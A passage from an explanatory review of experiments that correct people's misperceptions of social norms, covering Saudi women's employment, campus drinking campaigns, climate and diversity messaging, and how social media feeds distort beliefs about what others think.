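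The information did change one related belief. Informed students guessed that 21 percent of male students thought a preschool child would be fine if the mother worked, compared with 29 percent in the uninformed group. Male students accounted for this drop, and Alkhuzam and colleagues suggest that these men may have been reassuring themselves that women would not stay in the job market to compete with them. This explanation is speculative. The drop was the only clear effect among eight comparisons, and both groups' guesses were fairly close to the true share in the first round, 24 percent.

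Alkhuzam and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Bursztyn and colleagues partly to whether the men had children, claiming that childless men accounted for most of the effect in the earlier experiment. Bursztyn and colleagues report only that some effects seemed weaker in households with children, with no striking pattern. A more basic difference is that Bursztyn and colleagues gave husbands a practical choice about their wives' work, while Alkhuzam and colleagues asked mostly unmarried students about the future.

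*Information and Social Norms*, a 2020 paper by Aloud, Alrashood and colleagues, reports another experiment with Saudi students. The researchers told women at a large public university about the labor market and their female classmates' aspirations. The women had underestimated those aspirations, and afterward they thought they were more likely to work. But because the researchers gave them both kinds of information together, the labor market information may explain part of the change.

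### Results elsewhere

The most similar recent trial, *Norms Behind Closed Doors* (Boltz, Bustelo and colleagues, 2026), studied 1,732 couples with young children in Bogotá, Colombia. Nearly everyone supported mothers working, but men and women underestimated others' support, especially fathers', and often misjudged their own partner's view. After receiving personalized feedback on local attitudes, men were 9 percentage points more likely to put their wife first for a scarce career opportunity, while women's choices barely changed.

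Boltz and colleagues also report that one to two months later, informed women said they were searching harder for jobs. The effects appeared mainly among women who already had a job or were looking for one, which suggests that information does little for women who are outside the labor market for other reasons, such as the cost of childcare. The feedback did not change participants' own attitudes, which supports Bursztyn and colleagues' interpretation of the Riyadh results.

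Correcting people's beliefs about a norm can't do much where those beliefs are already fairly accurate. In Indonesia, an exception to the general pattern in the 60-country survey, people estimated fairly accurately how many men support mothers working for pay. In rural Bangladesh, misperceptions about gender norms were common but small on average, and low-cost corrections were not an effective policy.

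Talking about women's work is not always enough. In India, Diva Dhar and colleagues found that two years of classroom discussions changed adolescents' attitudes toward gender and boys' perceptions of what other boys thought. But Joshua Dean and Seema Jayachandran found that conversations with family members about women working outside the home had no effect. Erica Field and colleagues found that paying women's wages into their own bank accounts instead of their husbands' led more women to work and led men to think their communities were more accepting of working women. The intervention included no message about norms.

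### Saudi women's employment since 2017

The share of Saudi women working or looking for work roughly doubled within five years. It rose from 17.4 percent in 2017 to 23.2 percent in 2019, according to figures that Alkhuzam and colleagues cite, and reached 35.6 percent by the second quarter of 2022, as Arab News reported in *Saudi unemployment rate drops to 9.7% in Q2* (2022). It then leveled off, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Women Help Steady Unemployment at End of 2025* (2026) gives 34.5 percent for the last quarter of 2025. According to GASTAT, the national statistics authority, 29.7 percent of Saudi women had a job in the third quarter of 2025, about twice the share in 2017.

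The two experiments informed about 400 people, so they cannot have caused a national change. A wider correction of beliefs might have contributed, but the government was changing much else at the same time. It lifted the ban on women driving, relaxed the rules on separating men and women, and promoted women's employment under Vision 2030. Enrollment in higher education rose from 39 percent in 2010 to 74 percent in 2020. These changes would have made it easier for women to get to work or widened the range of jobs open to them, even if men's beliefs about one another had stayed the same. The reforms affected the whole country, so there is no comparison group of similar Saudi women without them.

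The surveys by Bursztyn and colleagues also provide some evidence that beliefs did not change before women's participation rose. In early 2018, young married men underestimated support by 25 points on average. In early 2020, men of the same ages underestimated it by about 29 points, although women's participation had risen by about a third between 2017 and 2019. Both surveys were online, and their samples may not be fully comparable. Neither included employers, parents or older relatives, whose opinions may also matter. But among young husbands, the misperception seems to have persisted through the first years of the increase. If it has shrunk since, seeing more women at work may be the reason.

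## Trials that tell people what others think, from campus drinking to climate

Bursztyn and colleagues corrected the beliefs of a few hundred Saudi husbands. Since about 1990, American colleges have tried to do the same for whole campuses by telling students how moderately most of their peers drink, and researchers have run dozens of trials to see whether students then drink less. More recent trials have applied the method to climate policy, diversity and the interests of future generations.

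### From a survey to a poster

The campus approach grew out of a 1986 study by Perkins and Berkowitz, which found that most students held a moderate view of drinking but thought the campus was more permissive. If some students drink to keep up with a norm that doesn't exist, publishing the real figures should make them drink less. Rice also argued in *College Drinking* that the usual warnings may do harm, because shocking headlines and scare tactics can make students overestimate how much others drink.

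In social norms marketing, a college surveys its students and advertises a true and reassuring result, such as "most students here have four drinks or fewer when they party". One of the first campaigns ran at Northern Illinois University. In *Changing the Perception of the Norm* (1996), Michael Haines and Sherilynn Spear reported that the share of students who thought binge drinking was the norm fell from about 70 to 51 percent over several years, while the share who said they binged fell from 43 to 34 percent. They had no comparison campus, so they couldn't tell how much drinking would have fallen anyway. Years of posters may also have made students more willing to give a moderate answer on a survey.

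Supporters of the approach also relied on correlations. According to Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Perkins' latest article included in special journal edition on college drinking*, students' perception of the campus norm predicted their own drinking better than the actual norm did. Campus Safety's *Perception is the Strongest Predictor of Alcohol Consumption on College Campuses* reports that students exposed to a program that reduced misperceptions did less high-risk drinking. But the students were not randomly assigned to these programs, and students' own drinking may influence what they think the norm is.

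In an older survey of 17,592 students at 140 colleges, students' views of the drinking norm varied widely within each campus, and the college they attended explained only a small part of the differences. Many students probably form their idea of the norm from the people they know, so a poster giving the campus average may not change the mind of someone whose friends do drink heavily.

### Posters, feedback and discussion

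A poster gives everyone on campus the same figure. It relies on students to notice the figure, believe it, remember what they had assumed, and see the difference. Its advantage is that it is public, so a student who sees it in the dining hall knows that others have seen it too, and may expect them to be less impressed by heavy drinking.

Students receive personalized feedback privately, usually from a computer or a counselor. They first report how much they drink and how much they think the typical student drinks, then see both answers beside the true average. A student who has 15 drinks a week and thinks the typical student has 12 might learn that the real figure is five. This corrects her guess and also tells her that she drinks three times as much as the average student. In *Targeting Misperceptions of Descriptive Drinking Norms* (2004), Clayton Neighbors, Mary Larimer and Melissa Lewis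 gave this kind of feedback to half of 252 heavy-drinking students. Three and six months later, those students gave lower estimates of the norm and reported drinking less than the others, and the change in their estimates accounted for part of the change in their drinking.

Feedback like this can reduce drinking without dispelling pluralistic ignorance. A student who likes drinking heavily, and cuts down after learning that it is unusual, is conforming to a more accurate view of the norm. She was not going along with a norm she privately rejected. The discomfort that Prentice and Miller measured at Princeton concerned approval, which a figure for drinks per week does not directly measure.

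Group discussion addresses approval more directly. Schroeder and Prentice worked with 143 students who had just arrived at college, because drinking is central to many students' social identity and students drink more after the move, especially those with little earlier experience. Some groups discussed how and why students misjudge one another's comfort with drinking. Others discussed how an individual can make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, students in the first set of groups reported drinking less than those in the second.

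Students in the two kinds of discussion ended up with similar estimates of how comfortable the average student was with drinking. Schroeder and Prentice concluded that talking about the misperception had weakened the norm's influence on students without changing their estimate of it. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* adds that the effect was strongest among students most vulnerable to social influence, as one would expect if the discussion had reduced social pressure. Miller thinks people accept a correction more easily when it explains how they were misled, which a discussion can do and a poster usually can't. But this was one small trial at one university, and it relied on students' own reports of their drinking.

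### What the campus trials found

Henry Wechsler and colleagues (2003), in *Perception and Reality*, made the first large comparison, using national student surveys from 1997, 1999 and 2001 to follow drinking at 37 colleges with social norms campaigns and 61 without. They found no decrease on any of seven measures of drinking at the colleges with campaigns, and two measures rose. Accounting for how long a campaign had run and how many students had seen it did not change the result.

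Wechsler and colleagues could not assign the campaigns, though, and colleges with a growing drinking problem may have been more likely to start one. Comparing trends only partly corrects for this, because a campaign that worked would look like a failure if drinking would have risen even faster without it.

In *A Multisite Randomized Trial of Social Norms Marketing Campaigns to Reduce College Student Drinking* (2006), William DeJong and colleagues randomly assigned 18 colleges either to run a campaign or not, and surveyed students by mail at the start and three years later. Students at the colleges with campaigns gave lower estimates of how much others drank and reported drinking less themselves, both per week and at parties. The difference in perceptions accounted for 16 to 40 percent of the difference in drinking, depending on the measure.

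The same team repeated the trial at 14 other colleges and reported in 2009 that the campaigns had failed. Students at colleges with campaigns did not drink noticeably less than students at the other colleges. Their estimates of how much others drank were not noticeably lower either, so the repeat provides little evidence about whether beliefs drive drinking. DeJong and colleagues suggested that campaigns may do less where many shops and bars sell alcohol near campus. With so few colleges in either trial, the difference between the two results could also be chance.

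David Foxcroft and colleagues reviewed 70 randomized trials with almost 45,000 participants in *Social Norms Information for Alcohol Misuse in University and College Students* (2015), published by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of health research. Many of the trials tested feedback to individuals, so the results are not mainly evidence about posters. Four months or more after the intervention, students who had received social norms information had about 0.9 fewer drinks a week than the others, against an average of 13.7. The share who binged was about 3 percentage points lower, against a baseline of roughly 44 percent.

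Foxcroft and colleagues judged these effects too small to matter for policy or practice. A college administrator could disagree, since emailing each student a personal comparison costs very little, and a 7 percent reduction across a campus of 20,000 comes to about 18,000 drinks a week. But the reduction may not be real. Students who have just learned that heavy drinking is unusual may be more reluctant to admit to it, and even slight underreporting could account for a difference of one drink in 14. The review's results are therefore consistent with a small benefit or none, but not with the large reductions that the early campaigns seemed to promise.

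### How a correction can backfire

An accurate figure can also move people in the unwanted direction, which researchers call the boomerang effect. In a 2007 experiment, Wesley Schultz and colleagues told homeowners how much electricity they used compared with their neighbors. Households that had used more than average cut back, but those that had used less increased their use.

Suppose a street has ten households, five using 20 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day and five using 40, so the average is 30. The utility tells everyone the average, and each household moves a tenth of the way toward it. The heavy users come down to 39 and the light users go up to 21. The street uses as much electricity as before, even though every household responded to the message. If the utility had written only to the heavy users, the street would have saved five kilowatt-hours a day.

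Schultz and colleagues found that when they added a smiling face to the notes for households that used less than average, those households did not increase their use. The figure alone conveyed a descriptive norm, and the face added an injunctive one. Light users might have risen somewhat toward the average even without a message, because an unusually low reading is often followed by a more ordinary one. But that would have happened with or without the face, so it does not explain why the face made a difference.

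Electricity users were comparing the average with their own habits. People can also compare it with their earlier guess, and the two comparisons may push them in opposite directions. Suppose a student has one drink a week, thinks others have eight, and learns that the real average is four. She could feel less pressure to drink because others drink less than she thought, or more pressure because she drinks less than average. A poster mainly prompts her to compare the average with her guess, because it doesn't mention her own drinking. Personalized feedback prompts both comparisons, which may be one reason researchers tend to offer it to heavy drinkers.

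### Donations to a climate lobby

A carbon tax experiment produced a boomerang effect that depended on people's earlier guesses. Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite (2026), in *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies*, recruited 1,587 Democrats and Republicans online in the United States. Participants guessed what share of registered American voters supported a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with the money used to reduce other taxes. A random half then saw their guess beside the true figure, 66 percent. Everyone next chose how to divide $10 between themselves and the Citizens' Climate Lobby, which campaigns for a carbon tax. Participants earned about $1.30 each on average, so only a few of these choices can have been paid out.

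Galdikiene and colleagues also asked everyone to estimate support in a separate online sample, to check whether participants had absorbed the information. Informed participants closed about 87 percent of the gap between their first guess and the true figure, compared with about 23 percent for uninformed participants. Informed participants who had guessed too low raised their estimates by about nine percentage points relative to the uninformed, and those who had guessed too high lowered theirs by about ten.

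But the informed participants gave slightly less on average, $1.97 compared with $2.19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table groups them by their first guess.

| First guess of support | Participants | Average gift, uninformed | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 66% | 890 | $1.83 | +$0.04 |
| 66% or above | 697 | $2.69 | −$0.60 |

Learning that others were less supportive than they had thought cut the second group's gifts by about a fifth, but learning that others were more supportive had no detectable effect on the first group. Weighting the two effects by group size gives (890 × 0.04 − 697 × 0.60) / 1,587, or a loss of about 24 cents per person, close to the 22 cents that Galdikiene and colleagues measured. Someone who looked only at this weak negative average would miss that nearly all of it came from people who had overestimated others' support.

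Galdikiene and colleagues suggest two reasons for the imbalance. Giving more costs a person money and giving less saves it, and people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. People may also dislike paying when others don't, and learning that support is lower than they had thought makes it seem more likely that others won't pay. Mathieu Lefebvre and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a tax experiment in three European countries, where examples of low compliance increased evasion but examples of high compliance had no significant effect.

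The evidence for the imbalance is moderate. If the information had affected both groups equally, a contrast this large would still appear by chance about one time in 45. The effect also didn't grow with the size of a person's error, though one would expect it to if the revised belief were driving the gift. Peter Andre and colleagues found the reverse pattern when they told Americans how willing others were to fight climate change in general. Donations rose, almost entirely because of people who had guessed too low, while those who had guessed too high did not give noticeably less. Galdikiene and colleagues think the word "tax" may explain the difference, because it reminds people of costs, but neither experiment tested this.

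Galdikiene and colleagues also asked participants for the smallest payment they would accept for a five-minute video call about climate policy with a stranger from their own party, who would learn how much they had donated. Informed participants asked for $13.15 on average and uninformed ones for $14.20. The researchers interpret this as an increase in public action. But the raw difference could easily be due to chance, and it became significant at the usual 5 percent level only after they adjusted for other characteristics, including the donation.

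The difference between the parties was clearer. The information lowered the price that Republicans asked by about $4 and, if anything, raised the price that Democrats asked. It may have freed some Republicans to discuss a policy they had thought unpopular, but the price fell about as much among Republicans who opposed the tax, who cannot have been hiding support for it. Also, nobody had to have the conversation. Galdikiene and colleagues invited one pair, who confirmed that they would attend but did not join the call.

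### Messages about climate beliefs, future generations and diversity

Geiger and colleagues used a similar design in their 11-country survey. All respondents saw their own estimate of how many fellow citizens thought humans were at least partly responsible for climate change, and a random half also saw the true share from the 2020 poll. The researchers analyzed about 3,360 respondents who believed this themselves, since they were the ones who might have been keeping quiet.

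The clearest change was in willingness to express an opinion on climate change among strangers, and it was very small. The effect was 0.05 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen informed person would be more willing than a randomly chosen uninformed one about 51 times in 100. The 90 percent credible interval runs from −0.02 to 0.11, so there may have been no effect. Willingness to change one's lifestyle and support for government action stayed the same.

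The respondents may not have believed the figure. To check, Geiger and colleagues ran a follow-up with 219 people in Brazil, where the gap was largest. Informed Brazilians estimated the consensus about 11 points higher than uninformed ones did, although their average of 73 percent was still well below the true 88 percent. The message changed beliefs in at least one country, but people's plans stayed the same. A separate trial of climate messages in 63 countries also found that a message about public consensus did not affect the climate actions and policy views it measured.

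A correction worked better in a study of "initiatives for future generations", such as government reports on the long-term impact of new laws. Psychologists first asked a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans about 20 such initiatives. Between 70 and 87 percent supported each one, and a second sample underestimated that support by 28 to 46 points. The psychologists then asked 796 people online to guess how many people supported the ten initiatives whose support had been most underestimated, and showed about half of them bar charts of the true figures.

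Those who saw the charts raised their estimate of public support from 52 to 76 percent. Their own support was 5.03 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.71 among people who had not seen the charts. This is a larger effect than in the climate trials, but the conditions favored it. The psychologists had chosen the initiatives that people misjudged most. They asked for people's own views right after showing them the charts, when it was easy to guess which answer the researchers hoped for. They also relied on an online panel. When the same team tested another message, a thought experiment about harm to a child in the distant future, it increased support for the initiatives in an online panel but had no clear effect in a later national sample.

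Isenberg and Brauer hid their purpose more carefully in *Diversity and inclusion have greater support than most Americans think*. They recruited 723 White Americans, about half in states that voted for Joe Biden in 2020 and half in states that voted for Donald Trump, and told them they were taking part in two separate studies. The first was a quiz in which players had to find the false statement among three. One group's quiz contained poll results showing that most Americans support diversity, and another's showed that support was growing. A control group had questions about life during the COVID-19 pandemic. After each round, players saw the answers with links to the original polls.

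In the second study, which was presented as separate, players whose quiz had reported majority support scored higher on a combined measure of inclusiveness, in both kinds of state. Those who had read that support was growing scored only somewhat higher. The measure covered attitudes and intentions, such as whether someone would speak up against discrimination. Isenberg and Brauer also gave participants a chance to post a message in favor of diversity and to click a link to advice on being inclusive, but they do not report those acts separately. The measures they list do not include beliefs about what other Americans think, so the quiz may have worked in some other way, for instance by making diversity seem important. They note that researchers have yet to test experimentally whether the misperception affects what people do.

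### Why the results differ

A correction can't do much if people's guesses were already close. Participants in the carbon tax experiment guessed 62 percent on average when the answer was 66, and the information moved the average belief by only about 1.4 points because upward and downward revisions nearly canceled out. The national survey that Sparkman and colleagues published in 2022 had found an average guess of 37 percent. Galdikiene and colleagues attribute the smaller gap partly to a better-educated sample and a cash prize for accuracy. Isenberg and Brauer found a similar contrast, with a gap of about 27 points in two samples from one online panel and 13 points in a sample that matched the country on party as well as age, race and gender, although that sample also answered in a different format. A trial's result therefore depends partly on whom the researchers recruited.

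People also have to believe the figure, which may be hard when it contradicts what they see. A student can read that most students drink moderately, then go to a party where everyone is drunk and doubt the figure without seeing the moderate drinkers, who are mostly elsewhere. Miller points out that to accept the data, people must accept that their own observations misled them, and that this is harder when the mistaken belief fits the institutions and traditions around them. To make their figures easier to believe, Isenberg and Brauer linked to the polls, and Galdikiene and colleagues offered participants a copy of the survey. Geiger and colleagues note that many earlier climate experiments used fictitious consensus figures, which were probably higher than the real ones and may have inflated the effects.

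It also matters whose views the message reports. Theory suggests that people respond most to groups they identify with, yet the message did little in the 11-country survey, where respondents identified very strongly with their nations (8.9 out of 10 on average). Identifying with a nation may not be enough, because people seldom face disapproval from the nation as a whole. A Brazilian reluctant to bring up climate change at dinner is thinking of the people at the table. The Saudi charts, by contrast, showed men the views of neighbors sitting in the same room.

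A message can describe what people do, approve of or believe, and these are not interchangeable. Geiger and colleagues told people what others believed about the causes of climate change, then asked about lifestyle changes. Informed respondents estimated that more of their fellow citizens would change their lifestyles than uninformed respondents did, but only by about 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. The informed respondents had learned that others accept the science and concluded, perhaps correctly, that others would not do much about it. Geiger and colleagues suggest telling people about climate action instead, but warn that such messages could backfire where few people act. For example, people told that 20 percent have given something up can infer that most have not.

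Finally, trials differ in whether they measure attitudes or behavior. The most successful recent trials, on future generations and diversity, measured mainly attitudes and intentions, which are easy to express. But pluralistic ignorance implies that a correction should change what people do in public and leave their private attitudes unchanged. When a poll raises someone's support for a proposal she had never heard of, the more likely explanation is that she takes its popularity as a sign that it is sensible. This kind of persuasion would work equally well if the majority were wrong.

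Whether learning what others think changes how people act also depends on what had been holding them back. Someone who fears being a minority of one may speak up after learning that most people agree, while someone who fears even one hostile reply may not. Miller describes an experiment by Lucy De Souza and Toni Schmader, who convinced men that other men approved of standing up for women confronted by sexism. This made the men no more ready to intervene themselves. Seeing another man intervene appeared to make them much more comfortable, perhaps because it showed them how to do it and what happened next.

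### When a real misperception has little effect

A misperception can be widespread and easy to correct and still contribute little to the behavior. One can see this by separating the steps through which a message has to work:

change in behavior = initial gap × share of the gap that the message closes × effect of belief on behavior

Suppose students think their peers have ten drinks a week, when the real average is five. Feedback closes half the gap, so the average estimate falls by 2.5 drinks. If students' own drinking then falls by 0.25 drinks a week, each drink of misperception was adding 0.1 drinks. At that rate, closing the rest of the gap would remove only another 0.25, so the whole misperception accounts for half a drink a week. Other causes of drinking, such as enjoyment, habit and cheap beer, would remain.

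The calculation assumes that the message affects behavior only through the belief, and that each further correction works as well as the last. It still shows why researchers should measure both beliefs and behavior. If a trial measures only behavior and finds no change, nobody can tell whether people ignored the message or the belief was unimportant. The table gives both results for the trials where they are available.

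| Trial | Belief about others | Behavior or stated view |
|---|---|---|
| Campus campaigns, 18 colleges | Lower estimates of peers' drinking | Less reported drinking |
| Campus campaigns, 14 colleges | No clear change | No clear change |
| Geiger and colleagues, climate beliefs | Up 11 points in Brazil | Slightly more willing to speak at most, no change in lifestyle plans |
| Galdikiene and colleagues, guessed too low | Up 9 points | Gifts up 4 cents, easily chance |
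| Galdikiene and colleagues, guessed too high | Down 10 points | Gifts down 60 cents* |
| Initiatives for future generations | Up 26 points | Support up 0.3 on a six-point scale |

*Includes 73 people who had guessed exactly right.

The failed campus trial and the carbon tax participants who had guessed too low both show no effect, but for different reasons. The campaigns at the 14 colleges did not change beliefs. The carbon tax information changed beliefs but produced no detectable increase in giving. This does not prove that the belief was irrelevant, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in gifts runs from 30 cents less to 37 cents more, and 37 cents would be a fifth of the average gift in that group.

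Most of these trials may also understate what a correction could do, because they inform scattered individuals while everyone around them behaves as before. A student who gets feedback by email still goes to parties with students who didn't get it. In the threshold models, a small push to everyone at once can start a cascade that the same push to a few people would not. Geiger and colleagues make a similar argument about the tiny effect they found on speaking up, since each person who speaks makes it easier for the next.

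To detect such a cascade, researchers have to inform whole communities and compare them with others, as DeJong and colleagues did over three years. Only one of their two trials found an effect. In that trial, students may have drunk less partly because they saw one another drinking less, but the mail surveys could not separate this from the direct effect of the posters.

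## Social media feeds and beliefs about what others approve

Most of the corrections in those trials reached people once, whereas social media gives users new evidence about other people every time they open it. Large platforms often rank posts by predicted engagement, or how likely a user is to like, share or reply to them. Users can easily mistake the resulting feed for a sample of what people think, although the ranking was not designed to represent opinion.

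### How a small group fills a feed

Ranking is one of several sources of error. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in an online community are hostile toward their political opponents. The table uses invented figures to show how differences between these 100 and the other 900 can lead the 100 to dominate what everyone sees.

| Source of error | Assumed difference | Hostile share of what people see |
|---|---|---|
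| None, each person counted once | None | 10% |
| Who posts at all | Hostile people are twice as likely to post | 18% |
| How often they post | They post five times as much | 53% |
| How many people follow them | They have 1.2 times as many followers | 57% |
| What the ranking favors | Their posts are 1.5 times as likely to appear | 67% |

Each difference multiplies the odds. The community has one hostile person for every nine others, so if hostile people are twice as likely to post, the odds become two to nine, and so on down the table. Showing the newest posts first instead of ranking them would undo only the last step, and 57 percent of what people saw would still come from the hostile tenth of the community.

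Readers may also misjudge what others approve of by counting posts instead of the people who wrote them, or by seeing more anger in a post than its writer felt.

### Many posts from few people

In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,090 Americans in three studies and took the true figures from earlier research. On Reddit, a discussion site, 3.1 percent of active accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment in 18 months, meaning one that software predicted nine in ten readers would find hateful, aggressive and disrespectful. These accounts wrote a third of all Reddit comments, toxic or not, so each wrote about 16 times as much as the average other account. Judging Reddit by its comments, or training a language model on them, therefore gives these accounts far more weight than their share of users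 warrants.

Participants guessed that 41 percent of accounts had posted such a comment. They also guessed that 47 percent of Facebook users had shared false news, but the true figure was 8.5 percent. According to Lee and colleagues, groups of 3 to 7 percent of users produce most of these kinds of harmful content.

They suggest that people notice roughly the right amount of toxic material but overestimate how many people post it. In the first study, participants guessed that the toxic accounts wrote 38 percent of all comments, close to the true 33 percent. But they also guessed that 38 percent of accounts were toxic, and people who knew neither figure might well give the same answer to both questions. People who spent more time on Reddit were no more or less accurate than others, which is a reason to doubt that the feed misled them.

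Guesses that drift toward 50 percent could explain much of the gap. Under the formula for such guesses, people who gave the evidence a weight of 0.5 would guess about 15 percent when the true share was 3.1 percent. To guess 41 percent, they would have to give it a weight of only about 0.1, as one would expect from people who have almost no idea of the true share. The median guess about Facebook was exactly 50 percent.

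The size of the gap also depends on the definition of toxic. When Lee and colleagues counted comments that only half of readers would find severely toxic, the true share of accounts rose to 33 percent, and the guesses were about eight points too high instead of 38. Participants seemed to understand the stricter definition, since they were good at identifying which of 20 sample comments met it. Their guesses were too high under every definition tried, so the direction of the error is better established than its size. The average guess was also below half, so participants on average still thought harmful posters were a minority.

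In the third study, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned some of 611 participants to make their guesses and then read the true figures, along with a statement that most people never share toxic content. The rest read about how Reddit was founded. Those who read the correction felt more positive and saw less moral decline in the country. They were also less likely to underestimate how many other Americans wanted less harmful content online. That misperception is closer to pluralistic ignorance than a wrong guess about the number of offenders is. Participants who read the correction were no less cynical and no more trusting of people in general. The comparison text was neutral, so other good news might have lifted their mood as much.

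### Views that people keep to themselves

A feed also leaves out whatever people decide not to post. In 2019, a racist photograph of the governor of Virginia surfaced, and social media users condemned him so widely that leading politicians demanded his resignation. A poll found that most Virginians, and Black Virginians especially, were more in favor of his staying.

Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, tested whether members of political communities on Reddit, called subreddits, keep quiet when they feel outnumbered, as Noelle-Neumann's theory predicts. They had the language model GPT-4 propose contentious topics, such as abortion and military spending, because existing posts would leave out the views people were already withholding. They then asked members whether each topic belonged in the community.

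The final data consist of 439 responses from 58 people in 12 subreddits. On each topic, participants chose the statement they agreed with and said whether most members would agree. They then imagined a discussion in which nobody had yet expressed that view and rated how likely they would be to post it from their main account.

When participants thought most members did not share their view, 72.1 percent of their responses fell short of "likely to post". But many people seldom post anything, and about half of responses fell short even when participants thought most members agreed with them. (The paper gives both 47.2 and 52.8 percent for the share likely to post.) Feeling outnumbered was therefore associated with an increase of 19 to 25 percentage points in responses that fell short. Zhao and colleagues asked for predictions about a hypothetical discussion and did not observe whether anyone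 kept quiet.

Even so, a difference of this size could change how a community looks. Suppose 60 percent of members hold view A, 40 percent hold view B, and everyone knows that A is more common. If 52.8 percent of the first group and 27.9 percent of the second speak, A's share of the comments is

(0.60 × 0.528) / (0.60 × 0.528 + 0.40 × 0.279) = 74 percent

Now suppose both groups wrongly believe B is more common. The two rates of speaking swap, and A's share falls to 44 percent. The majority view then looks like the minority view, as both groups already believed. Zhao and colleagues did not check whether participants were right about the majority, so we cannot tell from their data how often this happens.

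They did find a gap like the one in the first case. In r/politics, a large subreddit for American political news, 58.6 percent of active members reported liberal views, but 74.4 percent of the links shared there were liberal-leaning. One possible cause is that members with other views stay silent. But members can post only links to approved news outlets, and a few enthusiasts may post most of them, which could also explain the gap.

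Participants were more willing to support a view anonymously, and expected to upvote 65 percent of the views they thought unpopular, including about half of those they would not post themselves. Votes may reflect opinion in a subreddit better than comments do, though someone has to post a view before others can vote for it. Participants were also less willing to post unpopular views where moderators removed more posts, and more willing where they thought the members were diverse. Zhao and colleagues did not vary either condition, so these are only correlations.

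### Whether people allow for popular accounts

Because of the friendship paradox, well-connected people are overrepresented among a person's connections. People could in principle correct for this. In *The friendship paradox*, Charness, Feri and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. They placed 320 participants in networks of 20, where each person had one to four connections.

In each round, participants chose a number from 0 to 30. They earned the most by choosing

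best choice = (average choice of the other 19 + personal target) / 2

The target was 0 for people with one connection, 10 for two, 20 for three and 30 for four. Well-connected people therefore had reason to choose higher numbers, much as popular students may drink more. In some groups, participants saw everyone's previous choices. In others, they saw only their own connections' choices, although their earnings still depended on the whole group.

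Suppose the group's average choice is 12, but a participant sees only the choices of his two connections, who average 20. If he treats them as typical, he will choose (20 + 10) / 2 = 15. If he takes into account that they are unusually well connected, he will choose a number closer to 11.

Participants treated their connections as typical. In the first ten rounds, the choices of those who saw only their connections' choices differed from the best response to those connections by an average of 0.12, but were about 1.1 too high for the group as a whole. Participants who saw everyone's choices made almost no such error. The bias lasted through 30 rounds, even though it cost participants money and half of them spent ten rounds in a different position, where they could have noticed that their position affected what they saw.

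Unlike social media users, the participants had a map of the network and knew how everyone earned money. In a smaller experiment with nine people in a symmetrical network, Charness and colleagues found little bias unless participants lacked this information. That suggests the error would be at least as large online, but the main experiment had only eight independent groups in each condition. Charness and colleagues also inferred participants' beliefs from the numbers they chose rather than asking them.

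Not every trait varies with the number of connections. In *Friends as Sensors*, Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues (2026) compared randomly selected Twitter users with the accounts they retweeted. The retweeted accounts drew about 175 times as many views, but the news they linked to was about equally reliable, with median ratings of 91 and 90 out of 100. Someone who used popular accounts to judge how reliable the news people share is would be roughly right. Political extremity may differ, because an earlier study cited by Charness and colleagues found that American politicians with more extreme positions had more Twitter followers.

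### What ranking by engagement adds

William Brady and colleagues tested the ranking itself in a study published in Nature in 2026. They used Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), they recruited 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. For the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, each had one of three feeds, assigned at random:

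- an engagement feed, modeled on those of the major platforms
- a chronological feed, which showed the newest posts first
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which gave less prominence to the most prolific accounts.

Northwestern University reports that the third feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. But *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), published by Kellogg Insight at the university's business school, reports that the feed only reduced the influence of extreme users, without assessing the content of posts. If the researchers only reduced the influence of a few accounts, the drop in toxic posts is evidence that those accounts were responsible for many of them, whereas filtering out toxic posts directly would have reduced their number no matter who wrote them.

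Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed amplified moral outrage and political content most, by roughly 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. Kellogg Insight separately reports that the engagement feed showed 57.3 percent more political posts after the election. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language. If a chronological feed had the same proportion, that increase would make an engagement feed of the same length about 39 percent political.

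The engagement feed also led its users to overestimate how much their network disliked the other party. It made them less accurate about whether others approved of toxic posts, too, but in a direction the researchers had not expected. The two accounts differ on that direction. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, while Kellogg Insight reports that they thought their network was less tolerant of such posts than it was.

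The second version is more likely, because the researchers would hardly have been surprised to find that people who saw more toxic posts thought others approved of such posts. Brady also explains the second version by saying that toxic posts attract angry replies, and that users who see the fighting conclude that their network disapproves. Unlike students in the silent classroom, people on a social network can see others' objections, so they may conclude that a behavior is common and that most people dislike it, and they could be wrong about both.

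Users of the diversified feed saw less toxic and outraged content than users of the engagement feed and had a more accurate idea of what others thought appropriate. After the election, they reported enjoying Bluesky more. But the engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. Kellogg Insight reports that hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic or highly emotional posts, so a feed had little such behavior to change.

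Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not apply to other platforms. Like most trials of corrections, the experiment also reached scattered people, so it could not have detected a cascade.

### Reading anger into posts

Brady had earlier found that people misjudge even the posts they do see. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they were when they wrote their messages, and compared the answers with observers' judgments. The observers saw more outrage than the writers reported, and this error was larger among people who spent more time learning about politics on social media. In experiments, overestimating the outrage of individuals led people to overestimate the outrage of the whole group, and to think that hostile communication was more normal and the group more extreme.

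The observers may not have been entirely at fault. An author may write an angrier post than he feels, perhaps because he thinks his followers expect it. That would be preference falsification, and readers who judged the post correctly would still overestimate its author's anger. Brady said in a comment carried by the news service Nordot that initial data suggested this could not fully explain the effect, but that the study was not designed to separate the authors' motives from the observers' bias. Authors may also play down their anger when a researcher asks about it.

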